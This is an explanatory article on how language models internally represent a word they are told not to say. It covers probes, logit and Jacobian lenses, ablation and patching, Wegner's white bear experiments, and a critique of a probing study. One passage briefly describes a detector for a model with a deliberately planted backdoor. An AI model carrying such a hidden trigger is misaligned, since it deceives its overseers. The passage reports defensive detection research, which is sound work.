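# When a language model is told not to say a word: what happens to the word's internal representation

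## How a word can be active inside a model without being said

An avoidance instruction is a part of a prompt that names or describes something a language model should not mention, for example "Describe an arctic landscape. Do not mention polar bears." A model that complies might write about pack ice, wind and a fox, and its text will not show that the prompt mentioned bears. But the instruction contains the words "polar bears", so the model processes them before it writes anything. Interpretability researchers can examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, to study what happens to the concept afterward.

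Understanding how a model handles a forbidden word requires distinguishing four things. A concept is *active* when its *representation*, the pattern associated with it, is substantially present in the model's activations. It is *decodable* when a classifier can detect it in the activations. The model *uses* it when a later step of the computation depends on it. The word is *about to be said* when the model gives it a high probability of coming next. If a model is told not to mention polar bears, the concept can be active, decodable and in use while the words have almost no chance of appearing.

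### From the prompt to the next word

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes one token at a time. Today's chat models are nearly all transformers. At every token position a transformer keeps a vector, typically several thousand numbers long, known as the residual stream. It starts out encoding little more than which token stands at that position. Each layer then reads the vector and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the vector after layer $\ell$ as a running sum:

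$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting vector, and the other terms are what the two kinds of component have added so far. Layers can only add to the residual stream, so they remove something from it by adding its negative.

$\text{Attn}_k$ is the combined output of the attention heads in layer $k$. Each head compares the current position with earlier ones, gives each a weight, and copies a weighted mix of their information to the current position. This is how "polar bears" in the prompt can affect the vector at a position where the model is writing about wind. $\text{MLP}_k$ is the output of a feed-forward layer, which works on one position at a time, transforming the information already there and often retrieving facts. We would expect the concept to be present at the words "polar bears" in the prompt, but it is an open question whether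 it is also present at later positions, where the model is writing about something else.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix $W_U$, called the unembedding, to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities, and the effect is exponential, so a word whose logit is 9 below that of the top-scoring word gets about one ten-thousandth of its probability.

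Researchers usually look for a direction in the residual stream that represents a concept, and measure the concept's strength as the component of the residual stream's activation vector along that direction. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a hypothesis that holds for many concepts, with known exceptions.

A word can have a strong component in the residual stream midway through a model and still be very unlikely to appear in the output. In an invented example, the residual stream has four numbers and the vocabulary has three words, *bear*, *fox* and *snow*. The unembedding uses the first three numbers as the logits of those words, in that order, and ignores the fourth. Halfway through the model, the vector is (6, 2, 1, 0). If the model stopped here, softmax would give *bear* a probability of about 98%. The later layers add (−7, 5, 2, 0), which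 makes the final vector (−1, 7, 3, 0). Now *fox* gets about 98%, *snow* about 2%, and *bear* about 0.03%.

Subtraction is only one way to get there. The later layers could leave bear at 6 and raise fox to 15, and *bear* would end up near 0.01% simply by losing to a stronger rival. Or the middle layers could have stored the concept in the fourth number, as (0, 2, 1, 6). Then the later layers need only add (−1, 5, 2, 0) to give exactly the same probabilities as before, and the final vector still carries its 6, in a place the unembedding does not read. A measurement of the middle layer would find a strong bear component every time. It could not tell a suppressed word from an outcompeted one, or from one that was never on its way out. (Real models do have machinery for the subtraction, in the form of attention heads that lower a particular word's logit.)

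### Reading a layer

The simplest measuring tool is the linear probe. A researcher collects a model's activations at one layer, from texts that do and don't involve polar bears, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier also succeeds on new texts, the concept is decodable at that layer. This doesn't show that the model uses the concept, and Barez and colleagues list that inference among the inappropriate uses of probes. They also warn against treating low accuracy as proof that the concept is absent. A complex enough classifier can compute the answer itself from incidental traces, so they recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random representations.

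None of this has to matter if the goal is only detection. The survey describes a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built for a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger sets off. They took the difference between the model's average activations on a few contrasting prompts and scored new inputs along that direction. The detector ranked triggered inputs above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time, but it did not explain how the backdoor worked.

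A difference of averages like this one can also serve as a concept vector. To make one for polar bears, a researcher might record the residual stream just before the model answers "Tell me about polar bears" and subtract the average over many other subjects. The usual score is the cosine similarity between the activation $h$ and the concept vector $v$:

$$\cos(h, v) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\|h\|\,\|v\|}$$

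The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the toy example, the middle-layer vector has a cosine of 0.94 with the bear direction. Unlike a yes-or-no probe, the cosine is a graded measure, so one can compare the forbidding prompt with a prompt that never mentions bears, or with one that asks for them. Without such a comparison, a cosine of 0.2 means very little. The explainer *J-Space* (2026) also cautions that a direction made from contrasting examples may mix the concept with whatever else differs between them.

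The logit lens starts from the vocabulary instead. It takes a middle-layer vector and applies the final normalisation and unembedding straight away, as if the remaining layers did nothing:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

The logit lens produces a ranked list of tokens and needs no labelled examples. It assumes that a concept in a middle layer already lies along the direction it will have at the output. In the toy model, it would find the bear in (6, 2, 1, 0) but miss it in (0, 2, 1, 6). *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier findings that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

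### The Jacobian lens

Much of the recent evidence on unspoken concepts rests on a correction to the logit lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced at the AI company Anthropic. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first converts the middle-layer vector into its typical effect on the final layer, and only then applies the unembedding. The conversion is a matrix, one per layer:

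$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right] \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The fraction inside the brackets is the Jacobian, which measures how a very small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ shifts the final-layer vector at that position and every later one. $J_\ell$ is the average of this Jacobian over positions and over a thousand prompts of ordinary text. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. The J-lens also gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction in the residual stream, a row of $W_U J_\ell$.

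The averaging matters most for interpreting the results, because a Jacobian from a single prompt would mix what an activation generally disposes the model to say with what that prompt happens to do with the activation. The average keeps the general disposition. So if "bear" ranks high while a model obeys an instruction to avoid the word, the activation contains something that would make "bear" more likely, now or later, across ordinary contexts. A high rank doesn't mean the model will say the word here, because a context that forbids it is not an ordinary one.

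The "or later" also matters, because most of the lens's measured gain over the logit lens comes from counting effects on future tokens. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the method for the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, which Anthropic invited. He notes that versions of the lens restricted to a single token position only mildly outperform the logit lens on the paper's own tests. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) derives the J-lens mathematically as an expectation over anticipated outputs, which is compatible with this finding.

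An earlier correction, the tuned lens, trains a map for each layer to match the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the output too early, in place of the intermediate steps. Nanda attributes this to the map learning what a model in a basketball context will probably have computed by the end. The Jacobian captures only what a slight increase in "basketball" would make the model say. This difference is presumably decisive for a withheld word, because a tool that predicts the output well would show the fox and leave out the bear.

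On six sets of prompts where the model had to work out a known but unspoken intermediate word, the J-lens recovered that word more reliably than the other two lenses every time, though its lead over the logit lens, the simpler tool it replaces, was modest on two of the sets. *J-Space* gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" tops the J-lens list at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens shows "spider" only from about layer 26. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the two lenses on Minerva-7B, looking for prompts on which the model represented an answer without giving it. The J-lens flagged 25 of them and the logit lens 21, a difference that was not statistically significant at that sample size (p = 0.125). The J-lens's advantage looks real but is mostly limited to earlier layers, since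 the two lenses nearly agree in late ones.

### "Orange" in the middle, "edly" at the end

A copying task shows most clearly that a word can be readable inside a model even when the model is not about to say it. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the J-lens at the token "ook", in the middle of "crookedly". Across a range of layers the top word was "orange", with "lemon" sometimes ranked near it. Intermediate layers also gave "fruit", "thoughts" and "imagine", which fit the side task in general. In the last few layers, "edly", the token that completes "crookedly", replaced these words, and the model wrote it.

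A second version asked the model to work out 3² − 2 during the same copying. At the same token, the readout passed from "arithmetic" through "nine" to "seven" before it, too, switched to the next piece of "crookedly". Over many such trials, concepts that the prompt never mentioned almost never appeared. (An instruction to *ignore* a concept gave rates in between.)

The switch near the end is a general pattern. Gurnee and colleagues measured how often the top J-lens words included the model's actual next token. The rate is close to zero in the early layers, climbs slowly through the middle and jumps in the last few. The top words in the middle layers also tend to persist from one position to the next, as a topic would, but this fades in the final layers. The researchers used these and similar signs to mark off a band from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, which they call the workspace.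 The layers after it, which they call motor layers, determine the next token.

They also told the model that someone might have inserted a thought into its activations, then inserted one by adding the J-lens vector for "lightning" at the tokens of the user's message. The model named lightning only when the conversation reached the question of what it had detected, not earlier in its reply. So a concept can be active in the context without the model saying the word until it is relevant.

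The arctic prompt is a harder case than the citrus one. The citrus prompt asks for the concept, and its copying task gives the model no occasion to write "orange" anyway. In a description of the Arctic, "polar bear" would fit in many places. The copying result shows that a model's middle layers can represent one thing while it outputs another, but not how a model holds back a word it would otherwise have been likely to write.

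### Testing whether the concept does anything

The tools described so far only read representations, so they can't show whether a representation affects what the model says. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language account of the same research, raises the possibility that a representation is like a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To find out, researchers have to change the representation and watch the output.

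Ablation removes something. It can delete the whole output of a component such as an attention head, or take a single direction $w$ out of the residual stream:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

If the behaviour changes and the removal did not damage other concepts, the removed part contributed to that behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same behaviour by another path, so unchanged behaviour does not show that the removed part played no role.

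Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal activity instead of removing it. One could run the arctic prompt twice, once with "Mention polar bears" and once with "Do not mention polar bears", and copy the output of a single attention head from the first run into the second. If the probability of "bear" rises sharply, that head's output carries part of the difference between the two instructions. The experimenter chooses which layer, component and position to patch, and a poor choice can hide an effect.

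Gurnee and colleagues use a method related to patching that replaces one J-lens direction with another and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer. When they swapped in "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither word occurs in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap redirected the answer 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

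Another experiment shows that a word can be active inside a model without being used for the task at hand. The researchers gave the model passages in a language that the text never named, such as Spanish, and set it four kinds of task. The language's name appeared in the J-lens at similar rates in all four. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" inside the model changed its answer when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. When the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap.

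The choice of vector also matters. Gurnee and colleagues split ordinary concept vectors into a part that can be built from a handful of J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance. Yet when they repeated the think-of-an-item swap with both parts scaled to the same size, swapping the J-lens part put the new word in the model's top five outputs on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. A high cosine similarity with a concept vector may therefore come mostly from components that have little to do with producing the word.

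### Where the Jacobian lens falls short

The lens has one direction per token, so it can identify only concepts with single-token names. Gurnee and colleagues report that in a test scenario involving blackmail, the concept appeared as the fragment "black". "Polar bears" is at least two tokens and would also have to appear in pieces, and "polar" alone is poor evidence that the model is representing the bears in a text about the Arctic, which could easily mention polar nights. The researchers also tried a substitute, the template lens, which averages activations from passages that lead up to a given word. It recovers "blackmail", but like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips ahead to the answer.

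The readout is also an unstructured list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear in it without any sign of how they relate. This is a serious limitation for studying instructions to avoid a word, because a list containing "bear" and "not" looks the same whether the model has combined them into a prohibition or merely represents both.

The researchers cannot interpret some readouts, and they cannot tell whether the cause is noise, concepts without a one-word name, or content they fail to recognise. The lens shows almost nothing in roughly the first third of the layers, which may reflect the model itself or the lens failing that far from the output. The researchers also acknowledge that they drew the boundary between workspace and motor layers after looking at the data. The next token sometimes appears in the middle layers too, so a forbidden word found there could still be a candidate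 for output.

Nanda, whose team reproduced some of the findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, calls the J-lens a useful approximation and expects it to miss some concepts and produce false positives. Nanda thinks these errors matter more when researchers intervene on activations than when they only read them. A J-lens vector overlaps imperfectly with the direction the model uses, so ablating it removes only part of the concept. Subtracting more to compensate also adds the vector's error to the activation, which can disturb the output for reasons unrelated to the concept.

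## The white bear experiment and what "activated anyway" can mean

Many people have heard that trying not to think of a white bear brings the bear to mind. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) ask whether forbidding a concept likewise makes it more prominent inside a language model. The human evidence is more mixed than the saying suggests and includes two separate effects, so it helps to know what the psychologists measured before looking for the same thing in a model's activations.

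### The 1987 experiment

In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987) randomly split 34 students into two groups of 17. Each student sat alone and said whatever came to mind into a tape recorder for five minutes at a time. After a practice round, the experimenter asked one group to try not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they said "white bear" or thought of one. For the next five minutes, this group had to try to think of a white bear, still ringing the bell. The other group did the two tasks in reverse order.

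The researchers counted bell rings and spoken mentions, treating a ring and a mention that came together as one event. The average counts per student were:

| Group | While avoiding the bear | While trying to think of it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided it first | 6.30 | 22.06 |
| Thought of it first | 7.27 | 16.38 |

Students told not to think of a white bear still thought of it more than once a minute, usually when they had finished a sentence and fallen silent. They did think of it less often than students who were trying to, recording 6.30 thoughts of it in the first five minutes compared with 16.38. Every student had an instruction about white bears, so the experiment doesn't show how often people thinking freely would have thought of one. Some of the intrusions may have come from hearing the phrase and having a bell to ring for it, rather than from the effort of avoidance.

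Rebound is a different effect that appears after people stop avoiding a thought. Students who had just spent five minutes avoiding the bear thought of it an average of 22.06 times when they were then free to, compared with 16.38 times for students who began by thinking of it. They also rang the bell more often as this second period went on, whereas ringing declined over time in every other period.

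Wegner and colleagues suggested that the search for distractions causes the rebound. A student avoiding the bear thinks about the light switch, gets bored and moves on to another object. Each object becomes weakly associated with the bear and can later serve as a reminder of it. If so, using a single distraction should leave fewer reminders. In a second experiment, they told one group to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind. When later asked to think of the bear, this group did so 21.00 times on average, compared with 34.05 for students who had avoided it without the car and 15.47 for students who had thought of it first. The Volkswagen did not reliably reduce intrusions while students were still avoiding the bear, which suggests that intrusions and rebound may have different causes.

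### Searching, monitoring and mental load

Wegner's *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994) explains the intrusions by proposing that avoiding a thought takes two processes. The operating process takes effort and searches for other things to think about. The monitoring process takes little capacity and searches for the forbidden thought, to check whether the operating process is still needed. Normally the operating process has the stronger effect and the person mostly succeeds. But if stress, time pressure or a second task uses up the person's capacity, the search for distractions falters, while the monitoring process keeps running and makes the forbidden thought easier to bring to mind.

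This leads to the strong prediction that people under load who are avoiding a thought should have it on their minds more than people who are trying to concentrate on it. Wegner (2009), in *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing*, describes a word-association task in which people under time pressure blurted out a word more often when suppressing it than when concentrating on it. Wegner adds that ironic effects are often small, and that experimenters often need artificial loads to produce them.

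*Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) pooled 31 studies that compared suppressing a thought with concentrating on it. It reports differences in standard deviations (Cohen's d), where a positive number means that suppression produced more of the thought. Without cognitive load, the effect during suppression was −1.38, so people who tried to avoid a thought had it much less than people who concentrated on it. With load, the effect was +0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.61), but only 7 of the 42 effect sizes came from loaded conditions.

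Load may not explain the difference, because most of the unloaded studies asked people to report their thoughts, while most of the loaded ones used indirect measures such as reaction times. In Wang and colleagues' list of studies, the two loaded comparisons that relied on self-report were both negative, and the one unloaded comparison that used an indirect measure was +0.99. In that list, the type of measure predicts an ironic effect at least as well as load does. Wang and colleagues raise the possibility that the type of measure is responsible, and note that people may underreport a thought they were supposed to avoid.

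The rebound effect was small (0.19), and correcting for bias from small studies made it indistinguishable from zero, though Wang and colleagues warn that the correction is unreliable when results vary this much. In *Thought Suppression*, a review of the field, Purdon (2020) observes that psychologists accept the ironic increase as fact even though results are highly inconsistent and depend heavily on experimental artifacts.

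Asking people what they are thinking and timing their responses may also measure different kinds of activity. Wegner and Smart (1997), in *Deep Cognitive Activation*, distinguish a conscious thought, which a person can report, from an accessible one, which is ready to come to mind and can affect behaviour before the person notices it. They call a thought that is accessible but not conscious "deeply" activated. Someone trying not to think about a house, for example, may be slower to name the ink colour of the word "house". Deep activation is the closest human counterpart to a model that has a forbidden concept "activated anyway". But psychologists infer accessibility from its effect on behaviour, such as slower colour naming, whereas a probe can detect a concept even if it has no effect on what the model does.

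### Four claims about a model

"The forbidden concept is activated anyway" can be any of four claims, and each needs its own comparison.

- The concept is decodable. The comparison is with chance and with a probe trained on random representations.
- The concept shows raised activation. Its score under the avoidance instruction is above the no-instruction baseline, which is its score when the prompt sets the same task and never mentions the concept. Ramnauth and Scassellati compute this difference by subtracting a probe's output on a matched prompt without the concept from its output on the forbidding prompt.
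- The concept shows ironic excess. Its score is higher when the prompt forbids it than when the prompt asks for it, which is the comparison Wang and colleagues made for people.
- The model causally uses the concept's representation. The comparison is between an ordinary run and one with the representation ablated or replaced. A third run, with an equally large change in an unrelated direction, shows whether any disturbance of that size would have done the same.

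Some invented numbers show how these differ. Suppose a researcher computes the cosine similarity between the residual stream and a polar-bear vector, averages it over the tokens of the model's answer, and repeats this for 200 variants of each of three prompts.

| Condition | Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Describe an arctic landscape. | 0.05 |
| Forbidden | Describe an arctic landscape. Do not mention polar bears. | 0.12 |
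| Requested | Describe an arctic landscape. Mention polar bears. | 0.30 |

Forbidding bears more than doubles the concept's activation compared with not mentioning them, so there is raised activation. But the concept is still less than half as active as when bears are requested, so there is no ironic excess. A reader who saw only the first comparison might conclude that the white bear effect holds in models.

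Whether the concept is decodable depends on how much the scores vary from prompt to prompt, which the averages don't show. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, a cutoff halfway between 0.05 and 0.12 sorts about 96% of forbidden and absent prompts correctly. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the same cutoff sorts only about 64% correctly. With 200 prompts on each side, the averages would still differ by about seven standard errors, so the raised activation would be clear even though the score would be a poor detector for any single prompt.

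A concept can also be decodable without raised activation. If the instruction pushed the bear score down to 0.01, below the baseline, a classifier could often pick out the forbidden prompts by their unusually low scores.

These numbers don't measure whether the model uses the representation. To test that, the researcher might remove the polar-bear direction while the model writes under the forbidding prompt. If bears then start to appear in the text, the model was using the representation to keep them out. The model would also be using the representation if it influenced the rest of the text. Ramnauth and Scassellati give the example of a model that describes a kitchen without mentioning knives but brings in cutting boards and chopping. Kitchens have cutting boards anyway, so this would need a comparison with descriptions written without any instruction about knives.

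### Naming a word and forbidding it

The forbidding prompt in the table both names polar bears and forbids them, while the absent prompt does neither. The rise from 0.05 to 0.12 could come entirely from the naming. This problem, the mention confound, affects every comparison between a prohibition and a prompt that leaves the concept out.

We can isolate the effect of the prohibition by comparing it with a prompt that names the concept without forbidding or requesting it, such as "The last visitor wrote about polar bears. Describe an arctic landscape." If this neutral prompt scores 0.12, the same as the prohibition, then the prohibition has no effect beyond naming the concept. If it scores 0.20, the prohibition has lowered the concept's activation compared with merely naming it. An instruction can therefore partly suppress a representation even when activation stays above the no-instruction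 baseline.

One of Ramnauth and Scassellati's control prompts forbids an unrelated concept, which shows whether prohibitions in general affect the score. Another forbids the target through a description, such as "large mammal living in arctic regions", without using the word. This rules out simple repetition of the word as an explanation for the score, but a description good enough to identify the bear also brings the bear into the context. Other prompts mention the concept directly but keep it relevant to the answer, so they are closer to a request than to a neutral mention.

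Ramnauth and Scassellati distinguish negation, which changes what would make a statement true, from suppression, which tells the model to leave something out. "Penguins do not live near polar bears" is an example of negation, and "Leave out polar bears" is an example of suppression, even though it doesn't contain the word "not". They cite earlier research in which models often treated negated statements much like affirmative ones. This makes it plausible that "do not mention polar bears" activates much the same associations as "mention polar bears", but those experiments tested statements, and a model could handle instructions differently.

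### Mentioning and thinking

Wegner's students had to avoid a thought, so every intrusion was a failure. A model told "do not mention polar bears" can comply however strongly it represents polar bears, and it may need some representation of them to avoid mentioning them. "Do not think about polar bears" is a stranger instruction for a model because it could only refer to the activations. If anything counts as failing that instruction, raised activation does. Results from one instruction therefore do not necessarily apply to the other.

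Psychologists have also studied instructions closer to "do not mention". Wegner describes an experiment in which a speaker had to identify a triangle for a listener, while a second, larger triangle was visible only to the speaker. Speakers told to conceal the hidden object more often said "small triangle", which revealed that there was a larger one. A check for the word naming the hidden object would miss this leak, because it was in the adjective.

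### Which tokens the score comes from

An average over all positions can hide whether the bear signal comes from the instruction's own words or from the text the model is writing. Suppose a 14-token prompt contains a 6-token avoidance instruction where the bear score averages 0.40, and the score stays at its baseline of 0.05 on the other 8 tokens. The average over the prompt is then 0.20, four times the baseline, even if the score doesn't increase in the answer.

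Averaging over only the answer creates a different problem. When the prompt requests polar bears, the answer contains the words "polar bears", which raise the score at their own positions and possibly at later ones. This increase has nothing to do with how the model handles the instruction, and it could hide a real ironic excess. One solution is to have the model copy the same sentence in every condition, as Gurnee and colleagues did in their citrus experiment, but then the model doesn't have to keep the forbidden word out of its answer.

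### "Polar bears" and "avoid polar bears"

A concept vector built from prompts like "Tell me about polar bears" captures polar bears as a topic. A model following an instruction to avoid polar bears might instead represent "avoid polar bears" in a different direction. In a toy residual stream with two dimensions, the topic could lie along (1, 0) and the prohibition along (0, 1). A model that represents only the prohibition might have the activation (0, 5). Its cosine with the topic vector is zero, so a topic detector would not detect polar bears, even though the activation encodes what the model must not say.

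The two directions could also overlap, and then part of a positive score on the topic detector would come from the prohibition. So we can't conclude from a low score that the model has dropped the concept, or from a moderate one that it is in any sense dwelling on bears.

A detector for "avoid polar bears" needs two sets of contrasting examples. One set mentions bears neutrally, so that the detector doesn't just learn the topic, and the other forbids something else, such as submarines, so that it doesn't just learn that something is forbidden. Ramnauth and Scassellati trained their probes on prompts that evoke a concept and similar prompts that omit it, so their probes detect topics.

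### Where the human analogy breaks

In the 1987 experiment, a thought counted when a student noticed it and rang the bell or spoke. The counts therefore depended on the students' willingness to report. In a follow-up that Wegner and colleagues describe, students who had no practice at thinking aloud reported fewer intrusions. A model has no reported stream of thought, but researchers can inspect its activations directly, which removes the underreporting. This gives them a continuous score at every layer and token, so they have to choose a threshold for what counts as an intrusion. Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, but that reasoning is also generated text and may not describe the activations behind it.

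The forbidden word also stays in the model's context. A student has to remember the instruction, and Wegner and colleagues thought this was part of what makes suppression hard. When a distraction runs out, the student tries to recall the task and thinks of the bear again. A transformer can attend to the instruction at every token, and this alone could raise the word's activation, without anything like a monitor that searches for the forbidden thought. Cognitive load has no obvious equivalent either, because a transformer runs the same layers for every token however demanding the task is, although distracting text can compete for the attention heads.

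Rebound is even harder to apply to a language model. Wegner's explanation relies on new associations that the students form while looking around the room. A conversation does not change a model's weights, so any after-effect of an avoidance instruction has to come through the context. The instruction stays in the context even after a later message lifts it. If the model then writes a lot about polar bears, that may be because the conversation has already mentioned them twice. A fair test would compare this conversation with one that mentioned polar bears just as often but never told the model to avoid them.

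## Detecting a forbidden concept in the hidden states

Ramnauth and Scassellati found that a concept stays decodable in a model's hidden states, the residual-stream vectors at each layer, when the model obeys an instruction to avoid it. Their probes gave much higher scores to prompts that forbade a concept than to prompts that didn't mention it. But the forbidding prompts contain the forbidden word, and in one version of the measurement, most of the difference in scores is present before the first layer runs.

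### Five versions of each prompt

The study covers 17 concept categories, including white bears, weapons, self-harm and fraud. Each comes with contexts that invite the concept, 136 in all, and each context appears in five versions, which makes 680 prompts. For the white bear, one context is "Describe an arctic environment", and the versions differ in what follows it:

| Condition | Added to the prompt |
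|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing |
| Requested | Include white bear in the description. |
| Forbidden | Do not mention white bear. |
| Forbidden by description | Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions. |
| Unrelated prohibition | Do not mention flowers. |

(Ramnauth and Scassellati call the second condition "direct mention", but it is a request.)

They ran the prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and trained linear probes for each concept at every layer. The positive examples name the concept, as in "The white bear walked across the frozen landscape." The negative examples keep the setting but leave out the concept, though some come close to it, such as "A large animal moved through the snow." The probes were right about 80% of the time on examples held back from training.

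A probe's score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the probability that the concept is present. It is a poor measure of how active the concept is. A concept that scores 0.8 is not necessarily twice as active as one that scores 0.4, and two activations of very different strengths can both score close to 1.

The researchers also discarded answers that named the forbidden concept, so that those answers could not raise the score. Their output analysis includes 375 answers for the forbidden condition and 408 for the absent one. If the filter explains the gap, the model broke the rule about 8% of the time, and the results describe only runs where it complied.

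### Which tokens go into the score

The probes need one vector for a whole text, not one per token. Researchers call the step from many vectors to one pooling, and Ramnauth and Scassellati did it in three ways. They took the last token alone, the mean over all tokens, or only the tokens associated with the concept. For each method they reported the layer where the forbidden and absent conditions differed most:

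| Pooling | Layer | Absent | Forbidden | Forbidden by description | Requested | Forbidden minus absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 3 | 0.389 | 0.667 | 0.604 | 0.366 | 0.278 |
| Mean of all tokens | 1 | 0.160 | 0.792 | 0.664 | 0.761 | 0.632 |
| Concept's tokens | 4 | 0.073 | 0.883 | 0.556 | 0.873 | 0.810 |

All three differences are well clear of zero. Even the smallest has a 95% confidence interval of 0.209 to 0.337.

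The methods give different results for later layers. At the last token, the score for a forbidden concept rises sharply within layers 1 to 4 and then fades, while the score for a requested concept stays up through the middle and late layers. With mean pooling, the forbidden concept's score stays well above the absent baseline in almost every layer. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that the concept becomes more accessible while the model processes the instruction, and that later layers weaken it as the model moves towards a compliant answer.

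At the concept's own tokens, the forbidden score falls only slightly, from 0.883 at layer 4 to 0.846 at layer 32. The gap between the forbidden and absent scores narrows mainly because the absent score, which is the baseline, rises from 0.073 to 0.258 over the same layers.

### No consistent ironic excess

Ramnauth and Scassellati found that requested concepts score highest, forbidden ones somewhat lower, and absent ones far below both. They conclude that their results do not consistently show ironic excess. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) report a rebound, but they measure it in output probabilities. They also compare it with a baseline that includes a long distracting text, rather than with a request.

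The peak-layer scores seem to contradict that ordering, since the forbidden score is higher than the requested score under all three kinds of pooling. Two of the margins are only 0.010 and 0.031, and they occur at layers the researchers picked because the forbidden score stood out there. At the concept's own tokens, the requested score is higher by 0.02 to 0.07 at every later layer they list.

The large last-token margin, 0.30, is more likely to come from the wording of the prompts than from a real ironic excess. "Do not mention white bear" ends on the name, while "Include white bear in the description" has three more words after it, so its last token is further from the name. The score when the bear is requested is even slightly below the score when it is absent, so the measure can't be tracking how strongly the model represents bears. Comparing "Mention white bear" with "Do not mention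 white bear" would have put the name at the end of both prompts.

### The forbidden word is in the pool

Pooling over the concept's own tokens means taking the vectors at the words "white bear" in the prompt and using a probe to test whether they relate to white bears. A high score is expected there. An absent prompt doesn't contain those words, so its score has to come from other tokens.

In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 0 is the starting vector, before any of the model's 32 layers has run, so the word "not" cannot have had any effect yet. The forbidden and requested conditions have exactly the same score there, 0.802, which is already 0.583 above the absent condition. That gap is about 70% of the largest difference in the study.

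Mean pooling has a milder form of the same problem, because the mean includes the name. A probe can do very well by detecting which words are present. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for detecting and steering concepts, included a classifier that only counts words and doesn't use the model's activations. Its average AUROC, the chance of ranking a text with the concept above one without it, was 0.914, compared with 0.940 for a linear probe on the activations. Negation is much harder to detect. In *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), probes trained to tell passages full of negations from the same passages rewritten without them did little better than chance. So a pooled vector that contains a lot of information about bears may contain almost no information about whether the prompt forbids mentioning them.

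Ramnauth and Scassellati's difference nearly triples, from 0.278 to 0.810, when they change the pooling. The more plausible reason is that only one of the pools includes the forbidden word, rather than that one pooling method makes a better detector. Agarwal compared 19 pooling methods on three open models with everything else held fixed, and the best beat the last token by only 0.016 in average AUROC, though by 0.04 to 0.11 on concepts of medium difficulty. Those gains seem too small to explain the change Ramnauth and Scassellati found.

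The last-token result is the smallest of the three and the most informative, because information about the bear had to reach that token from another position. It still depends partly on the wording. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a sentence's vector lies closer to a paraphrase or to a sentence that shares its words but means something else. Shared words distorted the comparison at every depth, and on one of the two datasets last-token vectors did consistently worse than averaged ones. A cleaner design measures the concept at unrelated response tokens, as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) does with its copying prompts.

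### Forbidding a description

Prompts that forbid the concept by description instead of by name also scored well above the absent baseline under every kind of pooling, so repetition of the name can't be the whole explanation. Ramnauth and Scassellati report the largest difference for these prompts, 0.529, at layer 32, but that figure is less reliable than its narrow confidence interval suggests. The forbidden and requested scores listed with it match those for the concept's own tokens at layer 32, but the absent score is 0.138, compared with 0.258 in the other list. With 0.258, the difference would be 0.41.

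They then repeated the description test on two more open models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT, using mean pooling:

| Model | Absent | Forbidden by description | Requested by name | Largest difference from absent | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.138 | 0.553 | 0.772 | 0.511 | 1 |
| Mistral | 0.088 | 0.459 | 0.550 | 0.526 | 0 |
| Gemma | 0.131 | 0.537 | 0.708 | 0.481 | 28 |

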